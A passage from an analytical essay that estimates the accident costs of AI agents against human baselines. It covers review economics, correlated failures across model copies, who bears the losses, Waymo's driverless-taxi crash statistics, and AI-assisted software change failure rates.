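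The same calculation applies to human staff. A team that has done a million tasks in ten years without an $8 million loss could still have an expected loss of $24 a task. But the company can also draw on decades of other firms' experience with human workers, whereas an agent's record may be a few months old. Trout and colleagues doubt that an agent's past losses will predict its future ones, because the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

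Trout and colleagues also think the worst AI incidents are getting worse, citing invented refund policies in 2022 and wrongful death suits in 2025. This is weak evidence about the risk per task, because the largest loss so far tends to grow with the number of users even if each task is as safe as before.

Some researchers try to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to much larger numbers of them. In its largest trials, the deployment was a thousand times the size of the test. At that ratio, a test of 1,000 tasks would support a forecast for about a million, the number over which the company could expect its first $8 million loss. But the method assumes that real queries resemble the test ones, and an agent often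 does its worst damage in circumstances that no tester thought of. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model so that forecasts of its worst case become more accurate. Both methods forecast behaviour, so the company would still have to estimate what the failures would cost.

### When checking pays

The total should include the cost of review. Otherwise, a company could report almost no accidents by paying people to redo everything the agent does. Let *k* be the cost of reviewing one task and *v* the share of the agent's accident cost that review prevents. A reviewed task then costs *k* + (1 − *v*)*a*. Review lowers the total cost if *va* is more than *k*. The agent keeps its advantage over unreviewed human work if *k* + (1 − *v*)*a* is less than *h*.

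Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour and prevents 63% of accidents, the share of spreadsheet errors that single inspectors caught in Panko's experiment. A six-minute review costs $4 and prevents $3.15 in accident costs, so the agent's cost rises from $5 to $5.85 a task. If each review took a little over twelve minutes, the agent's cost would reach $10 and it would lose its advantage over people.

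Reviewing only the dangerous tasks works much better than reviewing every task. Suppose 10% of the tasks carry 80% of the expected loss, an average of $40 each. A six-minute review of each of these 30,000 tasks costs $120,000 and prevents $756,000 of accidents, so the company's net accident cost falls from +$500,000 to −$136,000. Reviewing all 300,000 tasks would raise it to +$755,000.

Xu and colleagues derive the same rule: step in when the expected loss avoided is at least as large as the extra cost of stepping in. They tested it on 1,000 real records of coding agents at work. Using the rule to choose which runs to review or restrict reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. However, Xu and colleagues assigned these losses using their own rules, so they were not actual financial losses. The method also requires identifying dangerous tasks beforehand. On 5,000 records, their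 risk score rated a bad run as riskier than a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company may do better by considering what each task could damage, since it usually knows which database holds the customer accounts.

All this assumes that the company decides what people check. Often the workers decide, and they don't bear the full cost of a mistake. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, and who chooses how hard to check the result. If the worker delegates, the chance of success is

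$$p_a + (1 - p_a)\,\varphi\,p_w,$$

where *p_a* and *p_w* are the success rates of the AI and the worker, and *φ* is the chance that the worker notices an AI error and so redoes the task.

In the example that Huang and colleagues use for their charts, the worker succeeds 75% of the time (*p_w*) and the AI 65% (*p_a*). Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the employer, who also bears 30% of the worker's effort. Suppose the task takes 3 points of effort and the worker is bad at spotting AI errors. If she delegates without checking, she loses an average of 1.4 points from the lower success rate but saves 3 points of effort, for a net gain of 1.6. Her employer loses 2.6 points and saves 0.9, for a net loss of 1.7. She delegates too much from her employer's point of view, even though she is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI.

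A better AI system can make this problem worse. A more efficient colleague needs only 1 point of effort to do the task herself. When the AI is right 65% of the time, she does it by hand, because she would lose 1.4 points by delegating. If the AI improves to 70%, she would lose only 0.7 points, so she delegates, and her employer ends up 1 point worse off than before the improvement. In the basic model, workers delegate everything or nothing, so a small change in the AI can change their behaviour abruptly.

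Delegating a task without checking the AI's work can't lower the success rate if the AI is at least as accurate as the worker on that task. But an agent that is safer on average may still be worse at some tasks, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on AI more for hard tasks, even where its accuracy is lower. As one remedy, they examine rewarding workers for the checking itself, if the employer can observe it.

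They also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician working alone got every finding right in 17 cases (44.7%), and the AI did so in 14 (36.8%). With the AI's output, the clinician got 15 (39.5%) fully right and took about a third less time. Chance could explain differences this small, and Huang and colleagues offer the exercise only as an illustration. They calculate that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors while spending most of the time on checking. A company could measure its own review in the same way.

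### When every copy fails at once

Two workforces with the same expected loss can expose a company to very different risks. Suppose each of 1,000 workers has a 1% chance per year of causing a $10,000 accident. The company expects 10 accidents a year, for a total loss of $100,000. If the workers err independently, the number of accidents will usually be between 4 and 16.

Now suppose 1,000 copies of one agent do the work, and all share a fault that has a 1% chance of being triggered each year. The expected loss is still $100,000, but the company loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 million in the other.

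Most real cases lie somewhere between the two. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for how the average of *N* similar quantities varies:

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{(1 - \rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2,$$

where *σ*² is the variance of one of them and *ρ* the average correlation between any two. Adding more agents shrinks the first term towards zero but does nothing to the second. For the company with 1,000 copies, the formula gives these results.

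| Correlation between copies' accidents | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation of the yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | $100,000 | $31,000 |
| 0.01 | $100,000 | $104,000 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $316,000 |
| 1 (all fail together) | $100,000 | $995,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 more than triples the spread. A government with thousands of such employers in its economy might not mind the wider spread, but a company with $5 million in the bank should. Simultaneous accidents can also raise the expected loss. If the support team can restore ten databases a week and 1,000 fail on Monday, customers wait far longer. If the delay doubles the cost of each accident, the expected loss rises to $200,000.

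Copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, as the repeated database trials by Kaya and colleagues showed. Different models also make many of the same errors, so buying from several suppliers may not avoid the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Part of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys, which would mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

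Tests from 2026 show the same pattern in newer models. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test that includes classifying passages from financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 of 483 passages wrong, including 27 of the same ones. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about two or three. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

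A weaker model can sometimes provide a more independent check. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but at only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. However, the weaker judges were less accurate, so adding them didn't always improve the vote.

People also make the same errors as each other, but few studies measure this for both people and AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people from another study. The measure is also odd, because two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

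Programming offers a closer comparison. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students independently wrote the same missile-defence program. At least two of the programs failed together on 1,255 of a million test inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if errors were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same task to coding agents and obtained 48 usable programs. At least two of these failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if errors were independent. But among the 13 agent programs written in Pascal, the language the students used, joint failures were 155 times the expected number. We therefore can't tell from these results whether agents or people share more errors, but neither group's errors can be treated as independent.

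Many of the agents' programs contained the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle around them. Even so, when Ron and colleagues had three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst trio failed on 419.

These overlaps can't be used as *ρ* in the table because they describe models given the same question. A company's agents mostly work on different tasks, so *ρ* depends on how often a single event, such as a bad model update, affects many of them at once. Nobody has published that rate. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one such event could affect many agents.

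An advantage of shared faults is that a developer can fix them in every copy at once. If the company tries each new version on 20 copies first and the fault appears there, it loses $200,000 instead of $10 million. The expected loss falls from $100,000 to $2,000. No training course does as much for 1,000 independent workers, and every new employee can repeat a mistake that an earlier one learned to avoid. The advantage disappears if the trial doesn't trigger the fault, or if nobody notices the error for months, as can happen with a slightly wrong price. An update can also introduce a new fault into every copy.

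Agreement between agents is useful when they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them brought prices closer to the asset's true value. When they all read the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the level with random traders alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning uniform systems by analogy with a single crop that one disease can destroy, and argues that several common objections to them fail. The objections it examines mostly concern unfair exclusion and lost information, and do not settle how a company should prepare for a $10 million loss.

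### Who bears the cost

In the earlier example of a firm that gained while its customers lost, the agent did no extra tasks. Extra tasks can make the loss to outsiders much larger. Suppose the company whose agents handle 300,000 requests would bear $8 of the $10 accident cost per task if humans did the work, and outsiders would bear $2. With agents, accidents cost the company $2 per task and outsiders $3, perhaps because agents lose fewer of the company's own files but send more messages to the wrong people.

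| | Human cost per task | Agent cost per task | Change over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | $8 | $2 | $600,000 − $800,000 = −$200,000 |
| Outsiders | $2 | $3 | $900,000 − $200,000 = +$700,000 |
| Everyone | $10 | $5 | $1,500,000 − $1,000,000 = +$500,000 |

The company's accounts show that agents have reduced its accident costs by a quarter. Outsiders lose $700,000, mostly from the extra tasks. Without those tasks, outsiders would lose $100,000 and the company would save $600,000, six times the amount needed to compensate them.

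This split also leads the company to do too many extra tasks. If the agent's fee is $2, an extra task costs the company $4, including its share of the accidents, but the full cost is $7. A task worth $5 therefore earns the company $1 but results in a net loss of $2 for everyone combined.

If outsiders could recover their losses in full, the company would bear the whole $7 and would drop such tasks. In practice, outsiders often bear the loss themselves. Xu and colleagues note that agent providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential damage, so the companies that use the agents also have uncompensated losses. These companies are then in the same position as the outsiders, and the provider has less reason to pay for a safer agent.

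Insurance can spread these losses, but it only encourages care if the premium reflects the risk. Xu and colleagues simulated customers who all paid the same premium for the same agent. Those with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per insured task, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Trout and colleagues, who include insurers and staff of a company that specialises in AI insurance, write that most agent risk currently falls under older policies that don't mention it and whose premiums don't account for it. Some insurers have begun to exclude it, which leaves the loss with the company that uses the agent or, if that company can't pay, with the people its agent harmed.

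## Worked case: driverless taxis

Driving is the task with the best matched accident records for agents and people. Waymo publishes how far its taxis travel without a human driver, and it must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. By the end of June 2026 the taxis had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo puts its rate of crashes with a reported injury at 0.67 per million miles, and the rate for human drivers in the same places at 3.77. With the mile as the unit of exposure,

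$$\text{gross} = 271.3 \times 0.67 \approx 182, \qquad \text{human baseline} = 271.3 \times 3.77 \approx 1{,}023 .$$

Driverless taxis had 182 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had 1,023 over the same distance. The net count is 182 − 1,023 = −841, or 82% fewer crashes. These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

These figures count crashes rather than costs, but the evidence on severity also favors the taxis. Waymo counts a crash as serious if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury. Its published percentages imply 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. Because a count of three is so small, chance could have affected it substantially. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, a reduction of between 85% and 99% if the human baseline is right. The count may also be slightly low, because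 Waymo marks a case as unknown when it can't get the police report in time. With two more serious crashes, the reduction would be 91%. Serious crashes make up under 2% of Waymo's injury crashes but nearly 6% of those expected from human drivers, so the taxis seem to have both fewer accidents and milder ones.

In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The figure assumes one injured person per crash, which is cautious, but "at least" is too strong for an estimate that depends on the human baseline.

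### Building the human baseline

Waymo's researchers calculated human crash rates from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. They included only passenger vehicles and the kinds of road the taxis used, which excluded freeways. Crash rates are generally higher in the denser parts of a county, so the researchers weighted each area's human rate by the miles Waymo drove there. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so they divided the recorded injury crash rate by 0.68.

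Without that correction, the baseline would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the net count about −513, still a 74% reduction. The 32% under-reporting figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the rate may differ between cities. Waymo made no such correction for serious injuries, so that comparison probably understates the human rate.

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but about 59% of the net reduction, because the human rate there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. If San Francisco's human baseline were twice the true rate, the net count for all five cities would shrink to about −565.

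Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its taxis and human drivers, so a collision between two human drivers counts as two. Police-reported crashes in America involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make the taxis look nearly twice as bad as they are. But in forecasts, counting vehicles can overstate how many crashes the taxis would prevent. A small fleet mostly collides with cars outside it, so each crash it avoids is one crash fewer. If taxis replaced every driver in a city, each avoided crash between two of those drivers would be counted twice.

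### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, studied companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, whereas human drivers reported only about half of their crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on and judged that only 22% were crashes a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

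That rate implies about 200 such crashes for human drivers. If 22% is about right for Waymo alone, counting every report would have made the taxis seem to crash about 45% more often than people. Changes in reporting can also distort trends. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. But part of that fall comes from a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many crashes with damage of $1,000 or less.

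IIHS's 68% reduction includes crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%, though from less than a fifth of the miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar gap in Waymo's own research. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 80% lower for injury crashes but only 55% lower for police-reported ones. Many minor crashes are bumps that a stationary car can't avoid. People are also less likely to report minor crashes to the police, sometimes to protect their insurance premiums, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

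The results by city are harder to explain. IIHS found a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo's release notes (2025) say it stopped displaying police-reported comparisons because California's records systematically miss crashes with only property damage. That would make the human rate too low and could account for much of the weak result in San Francisco, but it wouldn't explain why the reduction was so much larger in Los Angeles, which is also in California. San Francisco's police may record fewer minor crashes than those in Los Angeles, or the taxis may really do less well in San Francisco.

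IIHS checked the analysis independently, but it still relied on the companies' crash reports and Waymo's mileage. Insurance claims come instead from people seeking compensation. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the overall driving population. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so better safety equipment in newer cars explains little of the difference.

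These findings don't extend to other companies, which don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. Its results point the same way as Waymo's for intersections and single-vehicle crashes, but a mix of crash types can't show whether a company's cars crash less often than human drivers.

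Waymo's biggest safety gain over human drivers is at intersections. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The gain is much smaller for rear-end crashes. By June 2026, 88 of these had caused injuries, compared with 169 expected of human drivers.

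These figures allow a rough test of Koopman and Widen's worry that other cars might run into driverless taxis more often. Each two-car rear-end crash has one car that is struck, so the human driver would be the one struck in about 85 of the 169. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the taxi from behind, half the time while it was waiting at a stop sign or a light. If the taxi was also the one struck in nearly all of the 88, other drivers run into Waymo's taxis about as often as they run into human-driven cars, and the taxis have fewer rear-end crashes overall because they rarely hit the vehicle ahead.

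### Too few miles to compare deaths

As with clean tasks, a fleet has to drive about 3/*r* miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is at most *r* per mile. By June 2026 Waymo had driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need, but people have died in crashes involving its cars.

The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025, one person died in a San Francisco collision involving at least five vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo, landed in the road and died. In August 2026, a pedestrian died in a multi-vehicle crash in Dallas that involved a Waymo. Waymo doesn't appear to have been at fault in any of the three. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a crash involving two Waymos in November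 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries.

Two of those deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. With so few deaths, the true rate could be from 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The American average, about 1.3, is well inside that range, so the fleet could be far less deadly than human drivers or twice as deadly. Excluding the two deaths because other people caused them would require excluding such deaths from the human average too. That average also includes rural roads and freeways, so it isn't a matched baseline.

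The number of miles needed to settle the question depends on how safe the taxis are. If they prevent 80% of deaths, about 670 million miles would give a roughly 90% chance of showing that they beat the national average. If they prevent half, it would take about 2 billion miles for an 80% chance. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in spring 2026. At that pace it would reach the first total in about two years and the second in about eight, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. By then the software will have changed many times. Waymo already pools the miles from all its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare.

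Simulation gives some evidence in the meantime. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a simulation can include only the failures its designers know how to model.

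The record also provides little evidence about difficult conditions. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

### Faults in every car

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district counted at least 19 cases by late November, including five after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. In December Waymo issued a software recall covering 3,067 cars. The district reported further cases, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

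No child was hurt, so these cases add nothing to the gross accident cost. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, tens of millions of times a year by American estimates. The taxis may well do it less often per mile, but nobody has published matched figures. Waymo still had to fix a fault that could kill a child and that every car shared.

If Waymo had suspended the whole fleet until the fix worked and people had driven all those miles instead, there would have been more injury crashes. In spring 2026 Waymo estimated that its taxis were having about 13 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would have had. At that rate, a four-week suspension would have led to about 50 extra injury crashes. Austin's school district asked only that the taxis stay off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, which would have added far fewer crashes.

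Other faults have affected many cars at once. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because they could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. That December a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and taxis stopped and blocked streets across the city. Remote staff couldn't keep up with the cars' requests to confirm what to do at the dark lights. Blocked streets delay other people and can hold up an ambulance, but injury counts don't include these delays.

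The count can also miss crashes that a taxi helps to cause. Understanding AI describes a routing error in October 2025 that sent a taxi onto a freeway it wasn't cleared to use. The taxi stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. A crash like this one isn't among the 182, because Waymo compares only crashes in which something touches its car. It uses that rule because police data leave out vehicles that weren't hit. The rule applies equally to human drivers, but it favours Waymo if its taxis stop in dangerous places more often than people do.

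### Miles that replace nobody's driving

The net count of −841 assumes that people would have driven all 271.3 million miles. But some of those miles were empty trips to collect passengers or recharge, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. Waymo argues that extra traffic could cancel its safety gain only if it raised total mileage by over 80%, which the company considers unrealistic. At Waymo's own rates, the threshold is much higher, because the taxis would have to drive about 5.6 times (3.77/0.67) the miles they replace. The net count therefore stays negative as long as at least 18% of taxi miles replace human driving.

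The size of the gain still depends heavily on that share. As an invented example, suppose 40% of taxi miles are empty, and half the remaining miles replace bus rides or walks, or are for trips that nobody would otherwise have made. Only 30% of the miles then replace human driving, so the human baseline falls from 1,023 injury crashes to about 307, and the net count changes from −841 to about −125. This assumes the buses would run anyway. The calculation would understate Waymo's benefit if the taxis mostly replaced ride-hailing cars, because those also drive empty between passengers.

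Empty miles affect the accident rate as well, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

### An average driver or an attentive one

Waymo uses the average driver as its baseline because it wants to measure the change from current conditions. It would also like to compare its taxis with unimpaired drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Koopman's round estimate for deaths suggests their rate is three eighths of the average driver's. The table applies that ratio to injury crashes. This probably makes unimpaired drivers look too safe, because alcohol plays a larger part in deaths than in minor injuries.

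| Human baseline | Injury crashes expected | Net count for Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average driver, all miles replaced | 1,023 | −841 |
| The same, without the correction for unreported crashes | 695 | −513 |
| Unimpaired driver, all miles replaced | 384 | −202 |
| Average driver, 30% of miles replaced | 307 | −125 |
| Unimpaired driver, 30% of miles replaced | 115 | +67 |

The taxis have a lower accident cost than the baseline unless the baseline combines two assumptions unfavourable to them. The last row could still describe a real city, where most taxi trips replace bus rides and walks, and the rest replace trips by careful drivers.

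Waymo describes its service as comparable to ride-hailing, so its taxis often replace ride-hailing drivers, who are probably more likely to be sober than the average driver late at night. Waymo says there are no public data on those drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. But some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves home drunk, and for them even the average driver is too safe a baseline.

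An attentive driver is the better standard for judging a particular crash. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that on 23 January 2026, a child ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica into the path of a Waymo taxi. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its computer model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

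Even if the model is right, it covers only how quickly a driver would have reacted from the same position and speed. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a double-parked SUV might already have slowed to 10 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi was cautious enough for a school area, and reacting faster than a human driver would not show that it was.

### Whether to release cars before they are nearly perfect

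In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves estimated that releasing driverless cars early would save hundreds of thousands of lives. They compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, in hundreds of scenarios that varied how fast the cars spread and improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them. Early cars prevent some deaths immediately, and their experience on the road helps developers improve them sooner.

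In a simplified example, learning faster from public roads saves more lives than the cars' initial safety advantage. Suppose people cause 40,000 road deaths a year and driverless cars take over a tenth of all driving. If developers release the cars now, they are 10% safer than human drivers for ten years and 90% safer after that. If developers rely on testing instead, they release the cars after fifteen years, when they are 90% safer. Early release prevents 400 deaths a year for ten years and 3,600 a year for the next five, or 22,000 in total. Of these, 18,000 are prevented because developers learn faster from public roads than from testing, and 4,000 because the cars are 10% safer at first.

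By the same arithmetic, releasing cars that are 10% *more* dangerous than people would still save 14,000 lives. That result is a reason to be uneasy about the argument, because the added deaths come first and are certain under the assumptions, while the learning is a prediction. If developers can learn just as much from test drives with a human ready to take over, releasing the more dangerous cars only adds deaths.

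Koopman and Wagner's objection about unconfirmed safety is especially strong at a margin of 10%, because even billions of miles of driving might not be enough to confirm it.

Early release can also slow progress if a bad crash destroys public trust. In October 2023 a Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Kalra and Groves's argument holds only if the early cars stay on the road long enough to improve.

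Waymo cites the study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection, but its present case depends much less on the study's assumptions. Injury crashes fall by around 80%, a reduction IIHS also found, so the taxis prevent about 310 of them for every 100 million miles they take over from average drivers. That supports expanding the service in similar cities, but it is weaker support for a first winter in a snowy city or for a company that hasn't published its mileage.

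### What driving has that office work lacks

Cars have odometers, and American states estimate how far people drive in each county. No government counts the invoices clerks enter or the database jobs administrators run, so anyone comparing AI agents with office workers usually has to find a unit of exposure first.

The police write a report on most serious crashes, whether a person or software was driving, and a federal order also requires driverless-taxi companies to report their crashes. When an employee deletes a shared folder, there may be no record outside the firm and often none inside it. Police officers also grade injuries on a standard five-level scale, from no injury to death, so researchers can compare serious crashes in Phoenix with those in Atlanta. Firms have no common scale for a deleted database or a misdirected email. Even with these advantages, IIHS had to use judgement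 to sort hundreds of crash reports before it could compare Waymo with people. Software development has the records most like those for driving, because version-control systems log each code change and who made it.

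## Worked case: software changes and production systems

Developers save their work as commits, which are small recorded changes, and bundle them into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main program. The team then deploys the change to production, the live system that customers use. A software firm can therefore measure exposure in commits, pull requests or deployments. Its records of accidents are weaker, because often nobody works out which change caused a live system to fail.

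### Three measures of human failure

One common measure is defects per thousand lines of code. Panko puts the error rate for simple mental actions, such as entering a line of code, at 1% to 5%, or 10 to 50 errors per thousand lines. Those are errors the programmer missed, before anyone else tests or reviews the code, so live software should contain far fewer. The measure also depends on how wordy the code is. If an agent writes 200 lines where a person would have written 100, and both leave three defects, the agent's defect rate is half the person's even though its program is no better.

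The change failure rate comes closer to counting accidents. It is a standard measure at DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), it is the share of deployments that fail, while DORA's newer rework rate counts the unplanned deployments teams make because of problems in production. The blogger 7ynk3r (2026) reports in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* that in DORA's 2026 model of the returns on AI, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a firm adopts AI. The figures come from a model, so they are better read as plausible round numbers than as measured rates for people and AI. A failed deployment may cost very little if the team can undo it in minutes.

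*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA announced it would run no annual survey in 2026, so the latest annual edition is *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (DORA, 2025), based on a survey that nearly 5,000 people answered in June and July 2025. Its main conclusion is that AI magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the troubles of struggling ones. If so, the same agent could reduce accident costs at one firm and raise them at another, and an industry average would not describe either firm.

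Surveys of data-centre operators supply a third figure, the share of outages that operators trace to human error. It can't serve as *p_H*, the human accident rate, because it is a fraction of outages, not of changes. If a firm buys more reliable equipment and its staff err as often as before, human error will account for a larger share of its outages.

All three baselines are also getting harder to measure, because few developers still work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company where 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis had never used an AI coding tool, according to the tools' logs, but 36 of those 113 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. Most analysts therefore have to use a human baseline from the past, and a comparison between 2024 and 2026 also includes the effects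 of everything else that changed at the firm.

### Faults found in review

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) avoids that problem by comparing AI and human code from the same period. It covers 470 pull requests from open-source projects. The 320 that AI helped write averaged 10.83 issues each, and the 150 that CodeRabbit classed as human-only averaged 6.45, a ratio of about 1.7. Critical and major issues were also about 1.4 to 1.7 times as common in the AI group.

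CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool, and its report ends by recommending such tools. The company also couldn't confirm who had written what, so it looked for signs of AI help in each pull request and assumed that the rest were human work. Counting AI-assisted pull requests as human would probably make AI look better than it is. If a fifth of the "human" pull requests were AI-assisted and had as many issues as the other AI-assisted ones, the true human figure would be about 5.4 issues per pull request, and AI-assisted pull requests would have twice as many.

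Size may matter more, because CodeRabbit counts issues per pull request and a larger change has room for more of them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-made pull requests changed about 56% more lines than others by the same author in the same month. If the AI pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were larger by the same proportion, they had only about 8% more issues per line. This is a guess, since the two samples are quite different, but it shows that much of the gap could come from counting issues per pull request instead of per line.

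Many of the issues would never cause an accident. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, an article that CodeRabbit sponsored, gives 194 logic and correctness errors per hundred AI pull requests, 75% more than in human ones. That works out at 1.94 against 1.11 per pull request, which accounts for about a fifth of the total gap. Much of the rest concerns things like naming, formatting and readability. (The two accounts also disagree. The report says that AI code had nearly twice as many gaps in error handling, while the sponsored article says AI was almost twice as likely to check for errors.)

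Reviewers may also catch the logic errors before release. The sponsored article acknowledges that nobody can attribute individual outages in 2025 to AI.

### Failures per change and per developer

Counts of production incidents come closer to accidents, and they show how much depends on the unit of exposure. Cortex's *Engineering in the Age of AI* reports that each author merged 20% more pull requests and that incidents per pull request rose by 23.5%. Together these make

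$$1.20 \times 1.235 \approx 1.48,$$

or 48% more incidents per author. Someone who reads only the second figure will think software got about a quarter worse, while the staff who answer the emergency calls have nearly half as many again to deal with.

The replacement and expansion effects account for almost equal shares of this increase. If an author used to merge 100 pull requests and cause 10 incidents, the same 100 pull requests would cause 12.35 incidents at the new rate, a replacement effect of 2.35. The 20 extra pull requests would add 2.47, the expansion effect. This calculation attributes the whole rise to AI, which Cortex's data can't establish. Cortex compared all code over time, whether or not AI had written it, and doesn't say how many firms supplied the data. The comparison runs five quarters, from the third quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, although Cortex calls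 it year-over-year.

Cortex also reports a 30% rise in the change failure rate. The rate counts only deployments that the team rolled back, not failures that somebody repaired with a quick fix. Without the starting rate, the 30% figure is of little use for estimating cost, because it could mean a rise from 1% to 1.3% or from 20% to 26%.

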